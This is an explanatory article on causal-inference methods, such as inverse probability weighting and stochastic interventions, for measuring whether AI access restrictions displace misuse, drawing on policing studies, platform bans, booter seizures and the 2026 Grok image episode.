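# Measuring whether restricting access to an AI capability displaces misuse: stochastic interventions, inverse probability weighting and uneven logging

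## Displacement after an access restriction, and why simple counts cannot measure it

An access restriction limits who can use an AI capability, where, or for what. A provider may close accounts, switch off a feature in some countries or train a model to refuse certain requests, and a regulator may order it to do so. People who meant to do harm with that capability may then give up, or they may do the same thing with another system, which criminologists call displacement. Measuring displacement of AI misuse when nobody knows beforehand where it will go is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what would have happened under a different policy.

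The restrictions on Grok in January 2026 show the difficulty. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that users of the social network X can call on in their posts. After users had it undress women in photographs, X said on January 14 that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), from the non-profit AI Forensics, found people in minimal attire in about half of 20,000 Grok images sampled on X around the New Year. By January 13–14, with the first limits already in place, the share was below 10%, but Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit pictures. Nobody measured how many people who would have made such an image on X made it on the website instead, or with another company's generator, or not at all.

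### What counts as displacement

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". They distinguish usage restrictions, such as a filter on prompts, from user restrictions, such as identity checks that keep known scammers out. Here, a misuse event is one harmful or prohibited use of an AI system, whether or not anyone records it. Logged misuse is the part that a provider, hotline or agency records, and it can rise or fall even when misuse itself doesn't change. A tightening action is one dated step that makes access stricter. A cell is one combination of provider, region and modality (such as text, still images or video) in which an analyst counts both restrictions and misuse.

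Displacement is misuse that a restriction in one cell causes in another. It can cross platforms, as when Grok refuses a user on X and that user turns to a rival's image generator. It can also cross regions. Channels TV (2026) reported that X would block images of people in bikinis only in jurisdictions where such images are illegal, and a user there might connect through a country without the block. Displacement can also cross modalities, as when a person who can no longer edit a photograph makes a video instead. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) described one possible route, Grok's separate tool for images and video.

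Misuse of a second model counts as displacement only if the restriction caused it, and many malicious users work with several models anyway. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a returning influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that Anthropic flagged an actor that OpenAI had earlier disrupted. Neither case establishes displacement, because the actors may have planned to use the second tool from the start. If users feed one model's output into another, restricting the first could even reduce misuse of the second.

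*Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, by Clarke and Weisburd, uses "diffusion of benefits" to mean an unexpected fall in crimes that a preventive measure did not target. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of a university that installed a camera to watch its car parks. Thefts and vandalism fell from 138 in the year before to 65 in the year after. They fell just as much in the one car park that the camera did not cover, probably because offenders knew about the camera but not which areas it covered. Similarly, someone refused by one chatbot might assume that the others will refuse.

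The net effect of a restriction is the sum of the changes in every cell. If a block prevents 100 misuse events where it applies and causes 30 elsewhere, the displacement ratio is 0.3 and the net effect is 70 fewer events. If it causes 120 elsewhere, the ratio is 1.2 and the net effect is 20 more events. A block with a ratio below one can still increase harm, because the displaced events may be more serious than the ones they replace. The policing literature calls this "malign" displacement, and the more explicit images on Grok's website show how it could happen with AI.

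A single provider has little reason to look for misuse that moves elsewhere. Guerette's *Analyzing Crime Displacement & Diffusion* quotes a police officer on offenders who go elsewhere: "as long as it is outside of our jurisdiction, we don't care." A company that judges a restriction by its own abuse reports is in much the same position.

### Why the answer matters for policy

Almost every measure against misuse also hinders legitimate use. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* (2023), Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and give the example of a model that may not write about violence at all, and so cannot help with fiction that mentions it. They propose to assess the tradeoff with two ratios. The value ratio divides the total harm from misuse by the total value of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio divides the proportional cut in misuse by the proportional cut in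 legitimate use, according to their formula, though their definition in words inverts this ratio. The product of the value ratio and the targetedness ratio, as given by the formula, is the harm that a restriction averts for each unit of value it destroys.

Displacement changes this product. If a filter averts 100 units of harm on one platform and destroys 60 units of useful work, the product is about 1.7, which favours the filter. If half of the harm reappears on other platforms, the product drops to about 0.8, and the loss of useful work exceeds the harm averted. Legitimate users can also switch platforms, which reduces that loss, so movement between platforms does not always count against a restriction. Anderljung and Hazell touch on evasion in their discussion of AI-designed toxins. They concede that some actors could train their own models, but argue that having fewer people capable of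 harm is still worthwhile. They do not measure the effect, and they close by asking for empirical estimates of the tradeoff.

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) made a more pessimistic argument the same year in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They considered whether providers could keep propagandists away from language models by vetting applicants' purposes, admitting only trusted institutions or capping the number of outputs. They argued that unless enough providers did so, propagandists "can simply gravitate toward models with less severe restrictions". They saw this as a collective action problem, since each provider has a commercial reason to stay lax while others tighten. However, they thought monitoring and control can still deny hostile actors some financial benefit as long as the best model behind a controlled interface is well ahead of the best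 open one. The paper, which grew out of a 2021 workshop, describes its task as "inherently speculative" and has no data on anyone switching models.

The gap that condition depends on has since narrowed. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that open-weight models' safeguards are much easier to remove, although many users lack the skill or motive to do so. A less restricted alternative therefore exists, but recent work still relies on assumptions about how many people switch to it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that restricting individual deployments does little against misuse across the whole ecosystem, but does not measure movement between deployments.

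*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the welfare effects of open-weight release, with an explicit parameter for how fast adversaries find a substitute. In one example, defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 a year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, so defenders have roughly an 11% chance of deploying within the year and before adversaries find a substitute. If adversaries also found substitutes at a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance would be about 32%. The model also allows for safeguards that experts can remove but that still deter some opportunistic users. Both the speed of substitution and the share of users deterred need to be measured, and a provider can't measure either from its own abuse count.

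### Potential outcomes and spillover

Claiming that a restriction moved misuse means comparing two histories, one with the restriction and one without it. Statisticians make this comparison precise with potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the number of misuse events that would occur in a cell in a given week under a particular sequence of restrictions up to that week. Only one sequence happens, so an analyst observes one potential outcome per cell and week and has to infer the rest. The effect of a restriction is the difference between two potential outcomes for the same week.

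Most causal inference methods assume that a unit's outcome depends only on how that unit was treated. *Spatiotemporal Causal Inference with Arbitrary Spillover and Carryover Effects* (Mukaigawara, Imai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this assumption can fail. Spillover occurs when an intervention in one place affects outcomes in neighbouring or related places. Carryover occurs when its effects last into later periods. Displacement is a form of spillover, so a method that assumes there is no spillover also assumes there is no displacement.

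### Why a before-and-after count fails

Comparing misuse counts from the weeks before and after a restriction can misstate its effect, because providers tend to tighten access when misuse has just surged. On X, according to The Decoder, the flood of sexualised images began on December 31, the first limits came on January 8, and wider ones followed the next week, after authorities in several countries had intervened. Such surges often fade by themselves once the novelty wears off. Suppose a craze raises misuse on a platform from 100 events a week to 1,000, the provider tightens access, and the next week's count is 300. If misuse would have fallen to 400 anyway, the restriction prevented 100 events, but the before-and-after comparison shows a drop of 700. The comparison can also err in the opposite direction. If a restriction comes while a surge is still growing, misuse may keep rising, only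 more slowly, and the restriction will look useless or harmful.

This is confounding, because a third factor, the recent level of misuse, affects both the chance of a restriction and the misuse that follows it. War data have the same problem. *Causal inference with spatio-temporal data* (Papadogeorgou, Imai and colleagues, 2022) examines American airstrikes in Iraq. The vast majority were responses to insurgent attacks on American forces, and commanders planned only about 5% in advance. Bombed places were already violent, so in a raw comparison the violence that prompted the airstrikes would look like their effect.

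Counting activity outside the restricted space as well as inside it solves part of the problem. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset of moderation actions on online platforms, divides affected users' activity into four slices, covering activity inside and outside the moderated space, before and after the intervention. The outside slices can capture movement that an inside count misses, and when a platform closes a whole community, they provide the only data from after the closure. But comparing outside activity before and after a ban does not show that the ban caused a change. If the same craze is spreading everywhere, outside activity will rise with or without a ban.

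### Why an unrestricted platform is a poor comparison

A second approach uses a platform that did not tighten access to estimate what would have happened without the restriction on the one that did. This accounts for a craze that rises and falls on both platforms, but it fails when the displaced misuse moves to the comparison platform. In the invented figures below, each platform would have had 1,000 misuse events without the restriction, and in every case the restriction prevents 400 on the platform that adopts it.

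| What happens to the 400 events | Restricted platform | Comparison platform | Apparent effect | True net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stop | 600 | 1,000 | −400 | −400 |
| Half move to the comparison platform | 600 | 1,200 | −600 | −200 |
| All move to the comparison platform | 600 | 1,400 | −800 | 0 |
| All stop, and 100 more stop on the comparison platform | 600 | 900 | −300 | −500 |

The restriction looks most effective in the row where it did not reduce total misuse. Each displaced event counts twice in the restriction's favour, once for leaving the first platform and once for arriving at the second. Diffusion of benefits causes the opposite error, so the most successful restriction in the table looks the least effective.

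To pick a comparison platform that displaced users would never choose, an analyst must already know where those users go, which is what the study is meant to find out. Conflict researchers have had to make similar guesses about how far effects spread. Mukaigawara and colleagues cite one study of bombing in Vietnam that assumed the effects stayed within 2 kilometres of a hamlet, and another that used the same data with a 5-kilometre radius. AI platforms are not separated by physical distance, so an analyst cannot even set a radius. Adding all platforms into one total captures the displaced events if someone counts them, but it leaves no comparison platform, so the before-and-after problem returns.

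### The idea of weighting

If access to an AI capability tightens and loosens many times, an analyst can also compare weeks with a restriction to weeks without one, as long as they correct for the tendency of restrictions to follow surges. The correction uses the propensity score, which is the probability of the restrictions that actually occurred, given the recorded history up to that point.

In a hypothetical period of twenty weeks, ten weeks follow a surge and ten are calm. The provider restricts access in eight of the surge weeks and two of the calm ones. Total misuse across all platforms is 400 events in a surge week with a restriction and 500 in one without. In a calm week, it is 80 events with a restriction and 100 without. The restriction therefore prevents 100 events in a surge week and 20 in a calm one, or 60 on average. But the raw averages are 336 events in restricted weeks and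 180 in unrestricted ones, which makes restrictions appear to increase misuse.

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) corrects this by weighting each week by one divided by the probability of the treatment it received. A calm week had a 0.2 probability of being restricted, so each restricted calm week counts five times. A surge week had a 0.8 probability, so each restricted surge week counts 1.25 times. Unrestricted weeks get their weights in the same way. After weighting, each group represents ten surge weeks and ten calm weeks, and the averages become 240 with restrictions and 300 without, which gives the correct difference of 60.

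The outcome in this calculation was the total over all platforms, and the same weights would work for the count in any single cell. The calculation could therefore detect displacement wherever misuse was logged, without a guess about where misuse goes. It required a record of every factor that affected both the restrictions and the misuse, and some surge weeks in which the provider happened not to act.

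Papadogeorgou and colleagues built an estimator on this idea for maps of events that change from day to day. They used it to study what would happen if the probabilities of airstrikes changed, rather than the effect of a single strike. *Exhaustive adjustment-set selection and causal effects for distribution-valued outcomes* (2026), which develops a rival method, explains that the estimator uses repeated observations of one region over many periods and places no restrictions on spillover, but needs a correct model of how the treatment came about. The estimator has so far been applied mainly to war, first in Iraq and then in Vietnam and Afghanistan, in *Spatiotemporal causal inference with spillover and carryover effects* by Mukaigawara, Imai and colleagues (2026). Literature searches up to December 2026 found no published study that applies it to AI misuse, and its use on access restrictions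 is still a proposal.

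## What earlier restrictions did to misuse elsewhere

Most of what researchers know about displacement comes from decades of research on policing. There are fewer studies of online bans and takedowns, and their findings disagree more. For AI restrictions so far, researchers have counts of misuse on the restricted platform but much less data on misuse elsewhere.

### Hot-spot policing

Hot-spot policing concentrates officers on the few corners, blocks or addresses where crime is most frequent, which could push offenders to nearby streets. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies, 27 of them randomised experiments. On average, crime in the targeted places fell by 0.13 standard deviations relative to the comparison places, a small effect. Forty tests also measured crime nearby, typically within a block or two of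 each hot spot. It fell there too, by about 0.09 standard deviations.

Twenty-nine of the 40 tests pointed towards diffusion of benefits and 11 towards displacement. Only one of the 11, from an experiment in Philadelphia, was statistically significant. Foot patrols there cut violent street crime by 23% in their areas and still prevented more crimes than they displaced.

Other reviews broadly agree. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) concluded that displacement is not inevitable and that diffusion of benefits is more likely, though its meta-analysis included only 16 studies. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) looked at interventions in areas larger than hot spots. Crime fell significantly in the targeted areas, but across 20 studies there was no significant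 displacement or diffusion overall.

In a Jersey City study, police cracked down on one site for prostitution and another for drug dealing. Activity fell by 45% at the first and 58% at the second, and the surrounding blocks improved as well. The researchers also observed the areas and interviewed people whom police had arrested, which confirmed that offenders had not moved into the neighbouring blocks. This is better evidence than crime counts alone, but the study covered only two places and compared them with trends in the rest of the city.

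The main weakness of this literature is that most tests looked for displacement only in nearby areas. Braga and colleagues quote the criminologists Barr and Pease, who thought that some displaced crime will always fall outside the areas and crime types under study, so that "no research study, however massive, is likely to resolve the issue". CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, lists six kinds of displacement. Besides moving to another place, offenders may change the time, target, method or type of crime, or new offenders may take up the opportunity. A person who switches from editing photographs to generating video has changed method, which studies of neighbouring blocks don't measure.

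Averages can also hide opposite changes. During a police operation in Newark, overall violence fell in the surrounding blocks while robbery rose. Publication bias may also distort the averages. In the same review, journal studies reported an average effect on targeted places of 0.20, compared with 0.06 for theses, reports and working papers. If evaluators are more likely to publish when the neighbouring streets improve, the diffusion estimate is too high as well.

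Much of this may not carry over to AI. A drug dealer who leaves a familiar corner may lose customers and run into competitors, whereas someone refused by one chatbot can open another in seconds. But many people may never bother, and the policing studies at least show that not every offender is determined to find another place to offend.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, proposed a simple way to compare what happens nearby with what happens in the targeted area. Their weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) needs crime counts from three areas before and after an intervention. A is the target, B is the area where the analyst expects displaced crime, and C is a control area. With 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later one, the formula is

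$$\mathrm{WDQ}=\frac{B_1/C_1-B_0/C_0}{A_1/C_1-A_0/C_0}$$

Dividing by C removes any trend that all three areas share. The denominator measures the intervention's success in the target area, and the numerator measures the change in the displacement area. If crime fell in the target area relative to the control, a positive quotient means diffusion of benefits and a negative one means displacement. A quotient below −1 means that displacement outweighs the reduction in the target area.

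Suppose an access restriction cuts misuse on platform A from 200 events to 100, while misuse on platform B rises from 100 to 120 and control platform C stays at 200. As a ratio to C, misuse on B rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and misuse on A falls from 1 to 0.5, so the WDQ is 0.1 / −0.5 = −0.2. When the control doesn't change, the WDQ is the displacement ratio with its sign reversed. The displacement ratio here is 0.2 because 20 of the 100 events moved to B.

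If another 60 of the 100 events had moved to C, C would rise to 260 and the WDQ would become +0.06. An analyst would report a slight diffusion of benefits, although 80% of the misuse had moved. The quotient therefore has the same problem as any comparison with an unrestricted platform, and it also requires the analyst to choose B in advance. It is unstable when the restriction had little effect on A, because the denominator is then close to zero.

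In *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, Cahill (2011) applied the quotient to five public housing sites under redevelopment in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C., drawing rings of 1,000 and 2,000 feet around them. The results were mixed for Milwaukee and indicated diffusion for Washington. But the Washington housing authority had scattered residents across the city, and Cahill had no data on where they went. Any crime that moved with them would mostly have been outside the rings. Cahill recommends the measure to practitioners because it is easy to compute, but warns that it is descriptive. Bowers and Johnson designed it to detect displacement or diffusion, not to estimate the absolute size of either.

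### The Bogotá experiment

The largest experiment on the subject had less reassuring results than the reviews. In 2016, Bogotá let researchers assign extra policing by lottery among 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019, *Place-based interventions at scale*). For eight months, police nearly doubled their patrol time on 756 of the segments, adding 77 minutes to the usual 92 minutes a day. The city also offered better lighting and clean-ups on 201 segments, some of which got the extra patrols too.

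To avoid assuming how far crime would move, the researchers sorted the untreated streets into three bands by distance from the nearest treated street: up to 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, and more than 500 metres. They first tested for spillovers in the nearer bands, then used streets in the unaffected bands to estimate the direct effect. They also followed 77,848 streets outside the experiment but within 250 metres of it.

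Blattman, Green and colleagues estimated that the two programmes prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, but that reported crime rose by about 800, or 2%, across the city. The 90% confidence interval for the citywide change includes zero, so this isn't strong evidence that the programmes backfired. But the interval appears to rule out a citywide reduction of more than 2–3%, or more than 2% in the journal version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021).

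The estimated spillover is little more than one extra crime per hundred nearby streets over eight months, which is too small to notice on a single street and too small for most studies to detect. According to Blattman and colleagues, the median hot-spot study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each treatment group, and some studies measured spillovers only after the extra policing had ended. They argue that the earlier evidence, taken together, is almost certainly compatible with large harmful spillovers. Displaced misuse of AI could go undetected in the same way if users refused by one large platform scatter over dozens of small ones, because each small platform might show no visible change.

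Spillovers also made the statistics harder. Streets close to many experimental streets would have been near a treated one in almost any lottery, while isolated streets rarely would. Comparing streets near a treated street with the rest therefore mixes the effect of exposure with the differences between busy and quiet districts, and makes the results look more precise than they are. To address this, the researchers used randomisation inference, simulating the lottery many times and checking how unusual the real result was among the simulated ones.

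Property crime and violent crime seem to have responded differently. When direct effects and spillovers are added together, reported property crimes rose by 990 and violent crimes fell by 177. The fall in violent crime was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two changes was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief with a lasting motive goes elsewhere, while police may prevent a fight altogether. As examples of displacement, they cite drug traffickers in Mexico who moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased, and drunk drivers in India who changed routes to avoid checkpoints.

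Braga and colleagues object that the Bogotá experiment classed robberies, which are violent, as property crime and left out burglary and theft from the person. This weakens the contrast between property and violent crime. They also point out that the experimental streets were so close together that the treatment probably affected some of the controls. The Bogotá team had tried to address this by comparing streets at different distances, but if effects reached beyond 500 metres, its comparison group was affected too. The team also surveyed about 24,000 residents to check whether extra police might lead people to report more crime, and found no sign that the treatment changed reporting.

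If motive matters as much as this suggests, displacement of AI misuse should vary with the user. Someone who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photo because a feature on X makes it easy may stop when the feature disappears. A fraud ring that earns money from generated text has a strong incentive to find another model, so a single displacement ratio covering both would not describe either one accurately.

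### Online communities that moved

Researchers can sometimes follow a whole online community from one platform to another. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two communities on the discussion site Reddit. In November 2017, Reddit banned r/Incels, a misogynist forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. In February 2020, it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. Leaders of both communities set up their own websites and encouraged members to follow.

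The researchers collected posts from 120 days before to 120 days after each measure. They left out the 15 days on either side of the measure, when activity was erratic, then fitted a straight line to the daily counts before and after it and measured the jump between the lines. Daily posts dropped by 55% of their earlier average for The_Donald and by 73% for Incels. The numbers of active users and newcomers also dropped. These results imply rough displacement ratios of 45% for The_Donald and 27% for Incels, which are the shares of Reddit's lost posts that the new sites replaced.

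The people who moved posted more often than the average member had on Reddit because they were already more active, not because the ban made them post more. The researchers matched accounts with the same username on both sites and found that these users had been unusually active before the move, and that the typical one posted less after it. But the matched accounts made up only about 20% of the users on The_Donald's new site and 13% of those on the Incels site, and people who chose a new name could have behaved differently.

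The_Donald's posts also became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as leftists, the share that an automated classifier rated as toxic jumped by 42% and then slowly declined. If that share had jumped as much across all its posts, the number of toxic posts would have fallen by about 36% instead of 55%. Toxicity did not change significantly for Incels.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues summarise earlier studies of communities that Reddit banned in 2015. Those studies found even less displacement within the site. Users who stayed used much less hate speech, and the replacement forums they tried to create did not last.

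These studies counted activity in places where researchers expected it. The 2020 paper covers only the official successor sites, so a member who moved to a private Telegram channel looks the same in the data as one who stopped posting. The researchers chose the two communities partly because their members had moved together to public websites. With one measure per community, the effect of the move is also mixed with the effects of other events. Posting on The_Donald's site climbed after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. When the researchers left out the days from then on, the upward trend after the move disappeared.

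### Seized attack services and drug markets

A booter is a website that, for a few dollars, floods someone else's site or home connection with traffic until it stops working. This is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Like AI services, booters give unskilled people a capability they would otherwise lack. The FBI seized 15 booters in December 2018. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers and found only a temporary reduction in attacks.

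A larger campaign began four years later. On December 14, 2022, police seized the websites of 48 booters, about half of those in operation, and in May 2023 they seized 11, nine of them for the second time. For *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) had unusually good data because the seized sites redirected visitors to a page that the researchers ran. They could see who still tried to reach a booter and where those visitors went next. About a quarter of the visitors' IP addresses turned up at more than one seized site, which means many customers already knew of alternatives.

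Twenty-five of the 48 booters came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. Yet they struggled to win back customers, and their traffic stayed 80–90% below what the seized sites had received. The operation was a success if judged by the booters that police had targeted, but less so if judged by the number of attacks worldwide. Data on worldwide attacks came from four sources, two of which relied on decoy servers that record attempts to misuse them.

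| Source of weekly attack counts | Before December 2022 seizures | After | Significant fall at Christmas 2021, without seizures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | Yes |
| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 | No |
| Alerts from the security firm NETSCOUT (attack type typical of booters) | 100,000 | 70,000 | Yes |
| Booters' own published figures | 55 million | 45 million | No |

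All four fell, then recovered within about six weeks. The second round of seizures had no clear effect on any of them. So the attacks returned even though most customers did not go back to the seized booters. Vu and colleagues think new booters may have taken over the market, or users may have turned to new services or methods. The two largest booters, which had escaped both rounds, did not grow faster than before. Smaller newcomers accounted for the recovery, so an analyst who had watched only the largest competitors would have missed most of it.

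Even the six-week fall is uncertain. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four sources in the table recorded a significant decline the year before, when police had seized nothing. The authors treat their estimate as an upper bound on the effect of the seizures. They also chose the length of the effect partly by trying different start and end dates, which makes a significant result easier to find.

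An earlier British campaign shows how hard it is to interpret a difference in trends between regions. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people in Britain that such attacks are illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The rise elsewhere may show what would have happened in Britain without the advertisements, but some of it may have been displacement, if British users picked foreign targets instead.

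The best-known case in drug markets is AlphaBay, which police seized in 2017. Many of its users moved to a rival, Hansa, not knowing that Dutch police were already monitoring it. Vu and colleagues mention this as a precedent for the fake booters that the National Crime Agency set up to catch displaced customers. The case shows that users can move in large numbers when an obvious alternative exists. But the influx of users to Hansa doesn't measure drug sales or how many AlphaBay customers stopped buying online.

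### Grok's image restrictions

The wave of undressed images on X has been counted more than any other AI episode. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok had made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, including 23,000 of children, according to Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*. Both are estimates of what Grok produced on X during the surge, and neither follows individual users.

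X then limited image editing to paying users on January 8 or 9 (sources differ on the date). According to a Futurism timeline, Grok would still undress people for paying users, and its web version continued to do so for free. Malaysia and Indonesia imposed national bans on January 11, and X blocked revealing edits of real people on January 14. Hutchinson (2026), in *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*, attributes this change to the threat of further regional bans.

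By mid-January, AI Forensics had measured a steep fall in the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire. That share could have fallen because users made fewer such images or because they made more of other kinds. The paywall also changed who could use the feature. Even with exact counts, an analyst could not say how much of the fall was due to the paywall, the national bans, the later block or the end of the craze.

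In June, reporters at WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI removed the links WIRED had found. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports in *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) that there were dozens of images and videos, and that users had learned to get around the limits. It also reports that Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new safeguards worked.

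WIRED's search showed that misuse continued, but not how much. A few dozen examples from a search are not comparable with an estimate of millions from January. Users who evade a filter and stay with the same tool are also not displaced, because they only weaken the restriction within its own cell.

None of these counts covers the specialised "nudify" apps that compete with Grok for this use. Visitor numbers for those apps before and after each January date would help, but would not be enough to show whether the restrictions displaced misuse. Millions of people learned from the scandal that AI can undress a photograph, and some who had never tried Grok may have looked for an app, so traffic could have risen without any displacement. Traffic could also have fallen because the craze was ending everywhere, even as some former Grok users moved to the apps. An analyst would need to know how traffic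 would have developed if X had done nothing, and a single episode does not provide that comparison.

Lawsuits may eventually make better records public. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November 2026. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Virginia's allegation that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in permitting such images. If true, this is an example of the commercial incentive to stay lax that Goldstein and colleagues described.

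### Blocks that did not target misuse

Researchers did build a comparison for an older case in Italy. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT on privacy grounds, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italian data on web searches and anonymous browsing with a weighted combination of data from other countries, and found a significant increase in the use of tools for getting around internet blocks. This is evidence of movement across regions by users in general. The study did not measure misuse or how many of these people went on to use ChatGPT.

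In a more recent interruption, which affected far more capable systems, Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models on June 12, 2026, and restored them on July 1, according to an October 2026 article in Lawfare. This episode is more informative than a permanent ban because access changed twice in 19 days. If misuse of other models rose on the first date and fell back on the second, a steady trend could not explain both changes, although a brief surge in misuse that happened to fall in those weeks could.

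An analyst looking for that pattern would need daily misuse counts from other providers and for the Anthropic models that remained available, since the easiest substitute may have been an older Anthropic model. Nineteen days may also be too short, because serious misuse is rare and an organised group can wait three weeks for its preferred tool to return. If a group did wait, the withdrawal would have postponed its misuse without displacing it.

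## Defining the displacement effect with a stochastic intervention

When Anthropic withdrew and later restored two models, access changed only twice. Papadogeorgou and colleagues had a much longer record, 469 days of airstrikes and insurgent attacks in Iraq, and defined the effect of a bombing policy as an average over those days. Their definition can also describe displacement after access restrictions, but parts of it have to change because AI services aren't laid out on a map.

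### A time series of maps

The Iraq data consist of two maps for each day $t$. One map, $W_t$, marks every place American aircraft bombed, and the other, $Y_t$, marks every insurgent attack. Across all days, the maps show 2,246 airstrikes and 68,573 attacks. Papadogeorgou and colleagues treat the whole country as one unit observed daily, so their data form a single time series of maps rather than a panel of separate districts.

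The potential outcome $Y_t(w_1,\dots,w_t)$ is the map of attacks that would have occurred on day $t$ if the airstrikes up to then had followed the sequence $w_1,\dots,w_t$. It may depend on every earlier airstrike anywhere in the country. A strike on Baghdad in March could affect an attack in Mosul in June, and the researchers don't need to specify how far such effects spread or how long they last.

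For AI, each map becomes a list of cells. $W_t$ records which cells had a tightening action in week $t$, and $Y_t$ records the number of misuse events in each cell. A block on image editing in Britain in January may then affect video misuse on another company's service in Brazil in March. Allowing for such effects creates a huge number of potential outcomes. With ten cells, each restricted or not, there are 1,024 possible patterns in one week and about a trillion sequences over four weeks.

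### Policies instead of fixed restrictions

No data set could show the effect of each sequence separately. Papadogeorgou and colleagues therefore compare stochastic interventions, which are hypothetical policies that set the probabilities of treatments instead of fixing each one. For example, a policy $F$ might restrict each platform with probability 0.2 every week. The expected amount of misuse under $F$ is the average over all the patterns of restrictions that $F$ could produce, weighted by their probability.

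*Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin, 2026) explains why such averages are easier to estimate. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much misuse a platform would have if it and ten rivals were all unrestricted. If each of the eleven has an independent 50% chance of restriction each week, all eleven are unrestricted in about one week in 2,000, and the other weeks provide no information about that case without further assumptions. For fixed comparisons like this, the sample size needed can grow exponentially with the number of units that affect one another. When the question is about a policy, every pattern of restrictions the policy can produce contributes to the answer, so the required sample can grow much more slowly. The paper proves this for experiments in which the researcher assigns the treatments, and the advantage depends on the policy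 resembling the one that generated the data.

When providers impose and lift a restriction repeatedly, its probability is close to what they control. For example, a company that lowers its threshold for suspending accounts makes suspensions more frequent without choosing their dates. One could object that a regulator wants to know what a ban would do, not what would happen if the probability of a ban rose from 0.2 to 0.6. This objection is stronger for a permanent block, which a provider imposes once.

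### The expected number of misuse events

Let $B$ be any set of cells, and let $N_B(\cdot)$ count the misuse events in it. If policy $F$ governs the last $L$ weeks up to week $t$, the expected number of events in $B$ in week $t$ is

$$N_{Bt}(F,L)=\sum_{w_{t-L+1}}\cdots\sum_{w_t}N_B\big(Y_t(W_1,\dots,W_{t-L},w_{t-L+1},\dots,w_t)\big)\,F(w_{t-L+1})\cdots F(w_t)$$

The capital $W$s are the restrictions that happened before the policy started, and the policy doesn't change them. The small $w$s are the patterns that the policy could produce, and $F(w)$ is the probability of each pattern. The original papers use integrals instead of sums because an airstrike can hit any of infinitely many points, while a list of cells allows only finitely many patterns.

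A small example with $L=1$ shows the calculation. Platforms P and Q both offer image editing. A looser policy restricts P with probability 0.2, and a stricter one restricts it with probability 0.6. Both policies restrict Q with probability 0.5, independently of P. The misuse counts are invented and are the potential outcomes for one week.

| Restricted platforms | Probability, looser policy | Probability, stricter policy | Misuse on P | Misuse on Q |
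|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.2 | 200 | 100 |
| P only | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100 | 150 |
| Q only | 0.4 | 0.2 | 220 | 60 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.3 | 120 | 80 |

If we multiply each count by its probability and add the results, we get 190 expected events on P under the looser policy and 150 under the stricter one. On Q, the expected number rises from 87 to 101 under the stricter policy. In practice, an analyst sees only one row of the table in any week and has to estimate these averages from many weeks.

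The next step is to average over time. With $T$ weeks of data,

$$N_B(F,L)=\frac{1}{T-L+1}\sum_{t=L}^{T}N_{Bt}(F,L)$$

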